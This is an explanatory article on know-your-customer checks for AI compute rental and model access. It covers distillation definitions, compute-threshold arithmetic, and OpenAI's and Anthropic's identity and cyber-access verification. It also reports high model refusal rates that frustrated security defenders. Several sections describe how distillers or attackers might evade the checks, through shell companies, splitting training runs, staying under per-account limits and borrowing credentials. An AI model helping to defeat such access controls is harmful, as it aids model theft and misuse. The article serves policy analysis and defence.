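# Know-your-customer checks for AI computing power and model access: how they work, what they cost and whether they stop distillation and misuse

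## What is a know-your-customer check, and why is it proposed for AI?

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a seller establishes who a customer is, who controls the customer, and whether the customer's later behaviour fits the purpose given at the start. Banks run these checks to keep criminals from laundering money through their accounts. In recent years researchers, companies and legislators have proposed similar checks for companies that rent out the chips used to train and run AI models, and for companies that sell access to finished models. Supporters want to stop rival developers from training models on another company's outputs without permission, and to stop would-be attackers from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

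The idea came to AI from finance. American banks have had reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act since the 1970s, but regulators did not enforce them until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting. Egan and Heim (2023) recount that history in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* and propose a comparable duty for companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power, which Microsoft had already suggested. By 2026 the debate had shifted to the use of finished models. In April of that year, a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill against the extraction of American models, and a White House memorandum on the same subject followed a day later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). China rejects the accusations and has promised "countermeasures"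 if Washington uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

### The four parts of a bank's check

American banks have four duties, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces. As FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists them, a bank must:

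1. identify the customer and verify that identity;
2. identify and verify the beneficial owners of any company that opens an account;
3. understand what the account is for, and build a risk profile from that;
4. monitor the account, report suspicious transactions, and keep the customer's information up to date.

The international standard, which CFATF's *Recommendation 10* sets out for the Caribbean members of the global anti-laundering network, has the same four parts.

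The first part, identity verification, means matching a person or company to documents or records. The second part, identifying beneficial owners, means finding the people who in fact own or control a company, even if someone else signs for it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) defines these as every individual who holds 25 percent or more of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs it. In one of its examples, Betty holds 20 percent of a customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another, which makes her a beneficial owner because her stakes total 36⅔ percent. The customer may not name a nominee or "straw man" in her place.

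For the third part, the bank needs enough information to know what normal use of the account would look like. A bakery that expects to deposit a few thousand dollars a week gets a different profile from an exporter that expects to wire money to ten countries. In the fourth part, the bank compares the account's actual activity with that profile. If the bakery starts wiring large sums abroad, the bank should notice and may have to report it to the government. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, which is guidance for bank examiners, treats both as parts of one continuing process.

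Checking a document is therefore only a start, and a weaker one than it may look. FinCEN lets a bank accept a photocopy of an owner's driving licence. The bank need not investigate the ownership structure itself, and it may rely on what the company's representative says unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. A launderer with a properly registered shell company and a willing front man can pass the first two parts with genuine papers. If he is caught, it is because the account's use doesn't match its stated purpose. Since February 2026 banks may also skip the ownership check when an existing company customer opens another account, unless doubts have arisen or their own risk procedures call for the check, which makes monitoring even more important.

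Customers can also avoid monitoring once they learn where the thresholds are. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim describe how people responded by splitting their money across accounts and days to stay below that amount, a practice known as structuring. AI companies face a very similar problem.

Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, which accepts KYC duties in a few narrow settings but is sceptical of broader ones, sets out the assumptions behind extending these checks to AI. The argument is roughly that most transactions are nobody else's business, but some classes of transaction carry a heightened risk of crime that other remedies don't adequately address. It also assumes that knowing more about the customer would reduce that risk, and that the seller can tell precisely when a customer has entered the risky class. That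 last step is fairly easy for a bank, which can count the cash involved. Whether an AI company can measure anything as easily depends on what it sells and which abuse it is trying to stop.

### Where AI sellers could check

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes two points at which checks could happen. Cloud companies would check AI developers, and AI companies would check their users.

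At the first point, the seller is a compute provider, which rents out chips by the hour, and the customer is typically a developer who wants to train or run a model. Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme would apply here, to customers whose total computation passes a high threshold. It does not cover the use of finished models. Egan and Heim conceded that some less advanced models, which take little computing power to build, already raise concerns about biochemical weapons.

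At the second point, the customer sends requests to a finished model instead of renting chips. He may use a monthly subscription to a chat service, or an API, the interface through which his own software sends requests to a model and receives answers. He may also go through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's, each of which hosts models from several developers, or through an aggregator, a lawful service such as OpenRouter that gives customers one interface to many companies' models.

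These routes differ in who can identify the customer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines each one. A developer that sells through its own API can see the account details, the network the requests come from, the requests themselves and the pattern of use over time. When the same model runs on a cloud platform, the cloud company sees all of that and the developer may see little or nothing. Amazon, for example, promises its customers that it will not share their inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. An aggregator can present its own credentials to the company that hosts the model and spread one customer's requests over several hosts. The developer can then identify the aggregator but knows nothing about the person using it. A rule requiring developers to know their customers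 would have to define whether "customer" means the aggregator or the person using it.

Checks on computing power and checks on model access also affect different people. Someone who wants to build a rival model needs outputs to train on and computing power to do the training, so they may face both checks, unless they own their chips. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer from an existing model faces only the check on model access.

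### Distillation, permitted and adversarial

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a small company wants a cheap model that writes computer code. It sends 1,000 coding questions to a frontier model (one of the most capable models available at the time) and stores the answers. Then it trains its own model on the pairs of questions and answers, adjusting the student's parameters until its answers are close to the teacher's. If the training goes well, the student also gets better at similar questions that were not on the list. A request and its answer together are called an exchange, so the company has used 1,000 exchanges, far fewer than serious efforts use.

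The student learns selected behaviours from the teacher but does not acquire its parameters, design or full range of abilities, according to a Mint article based on Reuters reporting. A student learns more from an answer that comes with a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer, than from the answer alone. In the same article, Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, compares the difference to that between a mathematics book with worked solutions and one with only the results. Providers now usually hide these traces for that reason. CNAS also describes developers who use a stronger model to clean their training data or grade the student's attempts, and these exchanges may not look like copying.

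Distillation is ordinary engineering when it is done with permission. Companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that run on a phone or cost less to serve. OpenAI offers business customers a tool for this, and the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its models, used distillation to build Olmo 3. Stanford's Alpaca project and Microsoft's Orca research trained small models on the outputs of stronger ones.

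Adversarial distillation is large-scale distillation that violates the provider's terms or access restrictions. It uses the same technique as permitted distillation, and often the same requests. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop frontier models. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) says that each method it describes also has harmless uses, which makes detection hard.

Published definitions differ on what else has to be true. The Forum's definition focuses on the provider's terms of use, which the distiller often breaks, and on the risk that the student may acquire the teacher's abilities without its safety measures. Nationality plays no part in it, whereas CNAS's definition requires the extraction to serve a foreign adversary or an entity under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction or direction. An American start-up that used false accounts to collect millions of answers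 and train its own product would meet the Forum's definition but not CNAS's.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) takes a third approach and defines a "model extraction attack" by conduct. The term means unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, where the querying gets around access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid such training. The bill deals with nationality separately, under "entity of concern", which covers foreign companies based in or controlled from countries such as China and Russia, and any other foreign person who carries out such an attack. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that considers the bill a good way to address the problem, objects that the definition is too broad because it relies so heavily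 on breaches of terms of service. Under the text introduced in April, such a breach is enough by itself, so a customer who opened one account in his own name and got around no controls would still meet the definition if he trained a model on the answers against the provider's terms.

The choice of definition determines what a KYC check has to find out. Under CNAS's definition, a seller has to establish who is behind an account and which government that person answers to, which is the beneficial-owner question from banking. Under the Forum's, the seller has to learn what the customer does with the model's answers afterwards, which can't be found in a passport or company register. The House bill allows purpose to be inferred from monitoring evidence: the volume and timing of requests, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any match with another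 model's development schedule.

### Many exchanges or few

A distiller usually needs a large number of model outputs. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the student model's abilities depend in part on how many outputs the distiller can obtain, and the campaigns that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved more than 16 million exchanges in total. A check can therefore do some good without recognising every bad customer, by limiting how many outputs any one customer can get.

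Suppose a provider allows each account 10,000 exchanges before it asks for more proof, and a distiller wants a million. The distiller needs 100 accounts and, if each must belong to a different verified person or company, 100 identities that pass the check. The provider can also look for the pattern that 100 accounts make when they ask similar questions. If it closes half of them early, the distiller gets half the data and probably a weaker student model. The distiller can respond with structuring, as a money launderer would, and spread the activity until no single account stands out. The distiller can also avoid opening accounts altogether. According to Tom's Hardware, foreign actors have been buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. A limit on each account doesn't prevent this, because no single account has done anything unusual.

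Misusing a model can take far fewer exchanges than distilling it. Someone who wants a missing step in making a pathogen, or a way into a particular hospital's network, may need only a few, although an intrusion that an AI system carries out from start to finish can take a great many. A person who needs only a few exchanges can stay under the cap of 10,000 with one account. Suppose the provider's check rejects nine in ten false identities. The distiller in the example must then make about 1,000 attempts to get his 100 accounts, which gives the provider some 900 failures to learn from, while someone who needs only one account must make about ten attempts.

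To prevent low-volume misuse, a check must either keep the person out before he asks or deter him because he knows the request will be traced to him. BlueDot Impact gives the example of a genuine security firm that uses AI to find weaknesses in a bank's systems so that the bank can repair them, and of an unknown entity in North Korea that should not get the same help. The two might type identical requests, so the seller has to distinguish them by their identity and purpose. It has to judge both in advance, because monitoring, which banks rely on heavily, may come too late. But that judgment depends on the parts of the check that a shell company or a borrowed passport can get through.

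Mistakes also do more harm when the aim is to prevent misuse rather than distillation. One customer wrongly accepted may be enough to cause the harm, whereas one distiller's account wrongly accepted yields only a small part of a dataset. Wrong refusals affect people with good reasons to ask. The Cato Institute doubts that regulators or AI companies could separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work, and expects that they would err towards checking too much of it, which could drive honest firms out of the field. Checks deter only customers who have something to fear from being identified. A student in Ohio likely does, but an operator working for a foreign state is much less likely to.

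## How would checks on customers who rent computing power work?

Most people who rent chips would notice no change under Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal. The scheme would cover only customers whose use reaches a set number of operations, the individual multiplications and additions a chip performs. Egan and Heim proposed starting at the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the most capable models, which only a handful of developers could match. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so they expected that any customer above the threshold could afford the paperwork.

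Two months later, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) supported a higher starting threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). This figure came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and was more than had been used to build any model that existed in 2023. In both papers, they propose that the government review the threshold regularly. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while better defences against misuse would be a reason to raise it.

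### From the order to the report

In 2023, according to Heim and Egan, customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. The provider would therefore know about a frontier-sized order, for tens of thousands of chips, before the work began, and could run the check then. For customers who buy more time as they go, the provider would keep a running total of chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), with warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

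A customer who rents 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach a threshold of 10^26 operations after about 145 days. The first warning would come after about 72 days and the second after about 116. If the customer had not completed the check by the time it reached the threshold, the provider would cut off access.

Egan and Heim propose that the provider collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would also collect a date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity document number. The provider would check the answers against domestic and foreign government registries, which is more than American banks have to do to verify a company's owners. The customer would also explain in general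 terms how it plans to use the computing power. If it plans to rent the chips to others, the provider would investigate those sub-lessors too, because otherwise a middleman whose documents are in order could pass the check on behalf of anyone.

Some of the proposed warning signs concern who the customer is. The company may appear on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with certain goods. Its owners or board may have strong ties to a country of concern, or the source of its money may be unclear. Other signs appear only after the work starts, such as large flows of data to and from a country of concern, or activity that looks like training from a customer who said it would only run a finished model. A request for far more computing power than the leading models need would also be a warning sign.

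The provider would keep records of everyone it served or turned away above the threshold, but report only customers who match a high-risk profile. A new unit in the Commerce Department would receive the reports. It could order a provider to pause or stop service and fine providers that deliberately ignored the rules. Egan and Heim also wanted a ban on supplying above-threshold computing power to companies on the Entity List without a licence. US export controls at the time covered shipments of chips but not remote use of them, a gap the Remote Access Security Act is meant to close.

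A customer could still stay below the threshold at each of several providers, so the providers would have to share information about their customers. Competitors who do this risk breaking antitrust law. Egan and Heim point to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission found that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they ask for similar guidance on computing power. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Two cloud companies could use it to identify customers who are close to the threshold at both, but only if those customers appear on both lists under the same details.

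### What a provider can see

How these checks would work depends largely on what a provider can know without reading its customers' files. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) worked this out in *Governing Through the Cloud* from providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

A provider already holds its customers' names, payment details and network addresses, but customers can fake much of that. It also knows from billing which chips each customer used and for how long. Customers have almost no way to falsify those records, because the provider supplied the chips. Providers also measure power consumption and the traffic between machines for maintenance, and some measure how hard each chip is working. A customer could disguise these patterns, but doing so would generally slow the work down, which is expensive when a training run costs tens of millions of dollars.

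The provider can then calculate a customer's computation by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed actually used, and the seconds they were active. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) builds on this formula and proposes that providers report each customer's total twice a year to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau or to accredited auditors. But the total includes everything the customer ran, so it doesn't show whether 10^26 operations went into training one enormous model, training several smaller ones, or answering questions from the users of a popular chatbot.

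To tell these apart, the provider can look at how the chips behave. Training a frontier model keeps tens of thousands of connected chips steadily busy, exchanging updates with one another but sending little to the outside world. Chips that serve a finished model send short bursts of text to many different addresses and are often less busy at night. Software can learn to recognise these patterns. One classifier, trained on data from a set of more than 3,000 jobs, distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy.

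Heim and colleagues are cautious about that figure. Researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, and real customers vary more. Even one error in twenty may be too many if an error means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. Heim and colleagues would therefore have customers declare what they are doing, check the declaration with the classifier, and investigate further if the result is uncertain. They think this would probably work for large-scale serving and for large-scale pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. They don't claim this for small fine-tuning jobs, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and much distillation takes that form.

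Providers design their services so that they normally cannot see a customer's code or training data. They promise not to look without permission unless they must do so to keep the system running or the law compels them. Some also sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps the provider out. This makes it hard to catch distillers when they rent computing power. Training a model on a million of Claude's answers uses the same chip-hours as training it on a million answers of equal length written by hired experts, so the provider cannot tell the two apart from usage records.

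The same hardware might one day let a customer prove which dataset it used without showing it to anyone. Heim and colleagues report that nobody has fully validated this in commercial use, and that one proposed method for verifying training data requires the customer to share sensitive data with the checker. Even a perfect proof would show only which dataset the customer used, not whether the text in it came from someone else's model.

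### What a distiller's job would look like

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change.

Suppose a distiller takes an open-weight model (one whose parameters are published) with 37 billion active parameters and fine-tunes it once through on 6.4 billion tokens. That is what the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's disclosure would come to at 400 tokens each. The job takes

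6 × (37 × 10^9) × (6.4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 operations,

which is some 70,000 times below a threshold of 10^26. Heim and Egan estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. At that speed the distiller needs about 1,000 chip-hours. At the $5 per chip-hour that they assumed in 2023, the rental comes to about $5,000.

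If each exchange instead contains a very long reasoning trace and averages 25,000 tokens, the same 16 million exchanges come to 400 billion tokens, and the job becomes about 60 times as large.

| Job | Operations | Compared with 10^26 | Chip-hours | Rental at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 6.4 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10^21 | 70,000 times smaller | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 billion tokens | 8.9 × 10^22 | 1,100 times smaller | 62,000 | $310,000 |
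| Training run at the threshold | 10^26 | equal | 69 million | $350 million |

These numbers are rough. An example in Heim and colleagues' paper implies about half the speed per chip, which would double the chip-hours but leave the number of operations unchanged. Training on the data three times would triple both the chip-hours and the operations. Neither change would bring the distiller close to 10^26 operations, which would take about 450 trillion tokens with this model.

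The provider would also have little time to notice. A customer with 512 chips, the most a customer could usually get in 2023 without negotiating, would finish the smaller job in about two hours and the larger one in about five days. Neither job would set off the warning at 50 percent, and a twice-yearly report would probably arrive long after the customer had left.

The jobs are so small mainly because the developer of the open-weight model has already done the pre-training, and the threshold counts only the computing power a customer rents. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the broader argument that highly capable open-weight models make controls on a few cloud companies partly obsolete. The scheme would still catch a large developer that pre-trains its own frontier model on rented chips and also distils. The provider would learn who owns that developer, which is useful for enforcing export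 controls, but it would not learn about the distillation.

Even a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, would miss both jobs. A threshold of 10^21 would catch them, but it would also catch anyone who used about 700 chip-hours, which cost about $3,500 at the 2023 price and take an eight-chip server less than four days. A university group that trains a small model of one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens uses 1.2 × 10^21 operations, so its metered usage would look much like that of the smaller distillation job. Companies that only run models for their own customers would also pass the threshold eventually.

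Egan and Heim opposed covering all AI computing because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They based their design on the expectation that nearly every customer would be either far below the threshold or well above it, so few would be caught by accident. A threshold of 10^21 would fall in the middle of ordinary business. It would also undo their argument that checks on computing power would be far cheaper than financial-crime compliance because they would affect so few customers. Banks and other financial firms in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on such compliance in 2022.

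A better compromise is the tiered system that Egan and Heim also suggest, with a light identity check for all cloud customers and the full investigation only for the largest. A 2024 draft US rule would have required the light check for every foreign customer. If an AI company had traced a distillation campaign to a particular firm, records from these checks might help investigators who wanted to know whether that firm rented chips in the following weeks. The records would be much less useful for discovering the campaign.

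Small-scale misuse is also hard for providers to detect. Someone could rent a few chips, load an open-weight model and use it to search for weaknesses in other people's software. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that this use would probably not be unusually heavy enough for a provider to notice. Asking the model a few questions about a pathogen would be even less noticeable.

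### Ways around the check

The scheme has gaps even for the frontier training runs it was designed for, and its proponents discuss most of them. For example, a developer could split a run between several providers. Splitting it between one provider's data centres would not work, because the provider can see across all of them. Heim and colleagues reply that a threshold just above today's largest models makes splitting between providers impractical. If the next generation needs ten times as much computation, a developer would have to divide the run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one, and few companies have enough chips to be useful. Heim and colleagues also want providers to track how fast a customer is computing, as well as the total, to catch someone who trains a model for a few weeks at one company and then continues at another.

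That reply is weaker now than it was in 2024. Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates constantly, over connections of 400 gigabits a second or more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes newer methods that could in theory work with less than 100 megabits a second, thousands of times less. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised their machines only once every 38 minutes. That paper concludes that splitting is significantly more feasible than before, but leaves open how likely anyone is to try it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that spreading a run across providers also makes it harder to recognise as training. The scheme therefore depends more on information sharing, the part with the least settled legal position.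 A low threshold would make matters worse, because a distiller could get the smaller job in the table under 10^21 by dividing it between just two providers.

Customers could hide behind shell companies, as some do in banking. Proponents would have providers demand the names of beneficial owners and then investigate thoroughly, which they think is affordable because there would be so few customers. A provider could commission an intelligence report on a doubtful client, as banks sometimes do, and the government could carry out spot checks. This is plausible for a dozen frontier developers but much less so for thousands of small accounts. Egan and Heim also counted on a US rule, due to start in January 2024, that would require companies to report their owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so the rule is now much less help with American shell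 companies.

Customers can also avoid the checks by using a provider abroad. Heim and Egan estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are large enough for a big training run. American technology companies own most of them, so a US rule would apply widely at first. They accept that this might change if customers moved to countries with fewer rules or American providers transferred their overseas data centres to foreign companies. They therefore want other governments to adopt the same checks. Heim and colleagues also discuss selling advanced chips only to countries that do so. They concede that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies keep their lead in making chips. This condition would probably do more against frontier training than against distillation, since far more places can offer 512 chips than 48,000.

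Finally, a developer may own its chips, leaving no provider to run a check. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep the same records on their internal use. A company that reports on itself has reason to leave things out, so Heim and colleagues propose adding inspections, whistleblower protection and a registry of advanced chips. Executive Order 14110 also required owners to declare any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. A distiller that owned 512 chips would have about half a percent of that capacity, and could finish the larger job in the table within a week without appearing in any provider's records.

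## How do AI companies check who uses their models?

A distiller who owns chips can avoid the checks on computing power, but still needs answers from another company's model, and usually needs an account to get them. OpenAI and Anthropic ask some account holders for identity documents when they want certain features or models, and sometimes during routine checks on existing accounts. The companies' terms change every few months. For example, OpenAI's programme for security professionals had at least three different sets of access levels between April and November 2026.

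### From the passport to the company register

Suppose Ana runs a three-person company in Lisbon that looks for weaknesses in other firms' networks, and an AI company asks her to verify herself and her firm. She first photographs her passport. OpenAI and Anthropic both require the physical document and refuse scans, screenshots and digital IDs, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* (as of October 2026) and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* (as of August 2026). A user of OpenAI's forum, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture by mistake and then could not try again. A genuine passport shows that a government issued a document in Ana's name, but not that the person holding it is Ana.

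Ana then takes a live selfie, which software compares with her passport photograph. Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* explains that the selfie is meant to confirm that the person presenting the document is its holder. The software also looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. These checks make a stolen passport much harder to use, but Ana would still pass them if someone were paying her to open the account for them, because her face matches her passport.

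The seller can then compare her name and her company's name with sanctions lists and similar records. OpenAI mentions "compliance or risk screening" of businesses but does not name the lists it uses. Screening finds only people and companies that a government has already named and that still use the same name, so it would miss a shell company that someone registered last month.

AI companies can also check customers' devices and payments. When individuals apply for OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, the company looks at "device health", among other things, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, from July 2026. That usually means whether a machine has current software and shows signs of tampering, but an attacker's laptop can be up to date too. Payment shows that a customer has money, and a card in the customer's name suggests that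 their bank has checked them. OpenAI also uses payments to set usage limits. Since 6 October 2026 its API has had three usage tiers, called Build, Launch and Grow. OpenAI moves an organisation up automatically once its total purchases reach the next tier's minimum, so a well-funded distiller can move up as easily as an honest company can.

Finally, Ana provides her firm's legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI may also ask for a tax number, official documents and proof that she is authorised to act for the firm, and may check her answers against government registers. These steps can show that the firm exists and that Ana may act for it, but not who owns it. Neither company's published requirements for businesses include the names of beneficial owners, which a bank would have to collect, although OpenAI reserves the right to ask for more.

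### OpenAI's organisation verification

OpenAI introduced "Verified Organisation" status for API customers in April 2025 and warned that some organisations would not qualify. The customer needed a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, as Singh (2025) reported in Business Standard. One willing person could still have verified four or five organisations in a year. By October 2026 OpenAI had limited each person to verifying one account or organisation, and it may block access after repeated attempts.

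Verified status first unlocked features of OpenAI's reasoning models. A verified organisation could stream answers from o3, then one of the most capable models, receiving the text as the model wrote it. It could also get summaries of the reasoning behind answers from o3 and three related models, according to the OpenAI help page quoted in the forum thread *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*. These summaries matter for distillation because OpenAI hides the full reasoning traces. OpenAI required the same check for its new image model, and said in *New GPT Image Model in the API* that this would reduce abuse.

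Customers did not always need to show an ID to use o3 itself. According to another OpenAI page, which a user quotes in *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*, most customers in the two highest of five spending tiers had access to o3, and customers in the lower three could get it by verifying their organisation. Accepting a record of large purchases in place of an ID may be a reasonable way to catch fraudsters who use stolen cards and disappear. It is a poor way to screen for distillation, because a customer collecting millions of answers will spend a lot anyway.

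Analysts disagreed about how much the check would accomplish. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* expected it to help keep out malicious developers and those from hostile countries, and to tie each developer to a single client organisation. But Litan, an analyst interviewed for IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), pointed out that OpenAI verified organisations rather than individual users. If Ana verifies her firm with her passport and then gives her two employees access, OpenAI has not checked the employees' identities.

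Litan contrasted this with Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and connects access to its customers' own staff login systems. Google also gives administrators controls for its Gemini app, according to IT Brew. Such controls let Ana decide which of her employees use a model, but they would not reveal that a company was itself a front.

By October 2026 OpenAI had extended verification beyond API features to other products and programmes, which require a business check, an identity check or both. Its help page no longer lists the models that verification unlocks. Customers who fail can keep using whatever was available to them before, but support staff cannot overturn the result. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company may separately ask any user for government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services.

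### Anthropic's checks on people and owners

Anthropic began asking some individual users of Claude for ID in 2026. As of August, it described the triggers only in general terms: access to "certain capabilities", routine checks on the platform's integrity, and other safety or compliance measures. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic did not specify the uses concerned. This vagueness makes the check harder for distillers to avoid, since they have no published request limit to stay under, but ordinary users also can't know in advance what will trigger it.

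A contractor called Persona carries out the check, and OpenAI uses the same company for its cybersecurity programme. Persona collects and holds the ID images and the selfie. Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems, but its staff can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic is the "data controller", meaning it decides how Persona uses the records and how long Persona keeps them. It says that it does not train models on them and shares them with outside parties only when the law requires it.

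Anthropic could have chosen to receive less information from its identity check. For its separate age check, it receives only a pass or a fail, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. That would be enough to admit a customer, but it would be little help to an investigator trying to identify who was behind an account later. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy also allows it to collect facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that some laws treat as biometric data.

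Anthropic's restrictions on companies are older. Its terms already barred customers in unsupported countries, including China, but companies based there kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites Financial Times reporting on a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to any firm controlled from an unsupported country through ownership, wherever the firm operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The ban expressly covers firms more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

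Applying this rule can require tracing ownership through more than one country. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60 percent of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of Ana's company. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36 percent, which is below the limit. But the Beijing company controls the Singapore firm, so it can decide how that firm votes its 60 percent. Anthropic's wording on control would probably exclude Ana's company, although the announcement doesn't say how to calculate ownership.

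Anthropic does not explain in the announcement how it enforces the ownership rule. It asks businesses for their name, address and registration number, but these would not by themselves reveal a parent company two levels up. It may investigate large customers more thoroughly. For small ones, the published procedure seems better suited to confirming that a company exists than to checking who owns it.

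### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic ask for much more from people who want help with sensitive cybersecurity work. A model that refuses to write attacks also frustrates professionals who need to test whether they would work, and many defenders have faced high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities that the company withholds from everyone else.

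OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, and gave a few partner organisations models with fewer restrictions. In April it added more tiers, the highest of which gave access to a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic began by giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By October 2026 both companies admitted individuals to their lowest tier and kept the higher ones for organisations.

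OpenAI's programme is now part of its Daybreak security products. As of 30 November 2026, OpenAI offered two trusted tiers, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals on several general models for defensive tasks such as analysing malware or checking that a repair works, but the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their normal safeguards. Red adds specialised cyber models and covers authorised attacks on systems, though Red users need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The terms have changed quickly. In June the levels in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* were still based on GPT-5.5, and in August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber.

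If Ana applies for Blue as an individual, she must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. According to OpenAI, as of November 2026, she must also secure her account with a physical security key before she can start the identity check. The key is a small device that she connects to her computer or phone when she logs in. OpenAI first gave existing users until 1 September to get one, then extended the deadline to 1 October. According to Biometric Update, the identity check connects a real person to the account once, and the key protects the account at every later login. A criminal who steals Ana's password cannot use her approved access without the key, but Ana can still lend the key to somebody.

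OpenAI decides eligibility separately from the identity check. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing Persona's check and still being refused. The researcher suspected a software fault, and OpenAI's support staff could not help. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it chose not to disclose, but an applicant can't tell such a refusal from an error. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had corrected a technical problem in its verification process, withdrawn access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their holders to reapply.

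Organisations apply through a separate process. In the application that OpenAI used in August 2026, the applicant company described its intended work, and the person applying on its behalf showed a government ID. The company also promised to report any change in its answers and not to share its login details. It accepted liability if someone used those details in breach of the terms and harmed a third party. This liability gives a company with assets a strong reason to be careful, but it matters much less to a shell company with none.

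Anthropic publishes more about the evidence it wants. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October and revised again by early December, replaced a single level of access with three. Defense Access is for defensive work and is open to individuals. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

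To get Red Team Access, Ana's firm could show an established credential, such as an accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attacks that reveal weaknesses). If it has none, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with recognised certifications, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. This evidence is much harder to fake than an identity. Someone who buys a year-old shell company still needs two certified testers and some evidence of real work. A hostile government could assemble all of that with enough time, but a lone criminal would struggle.

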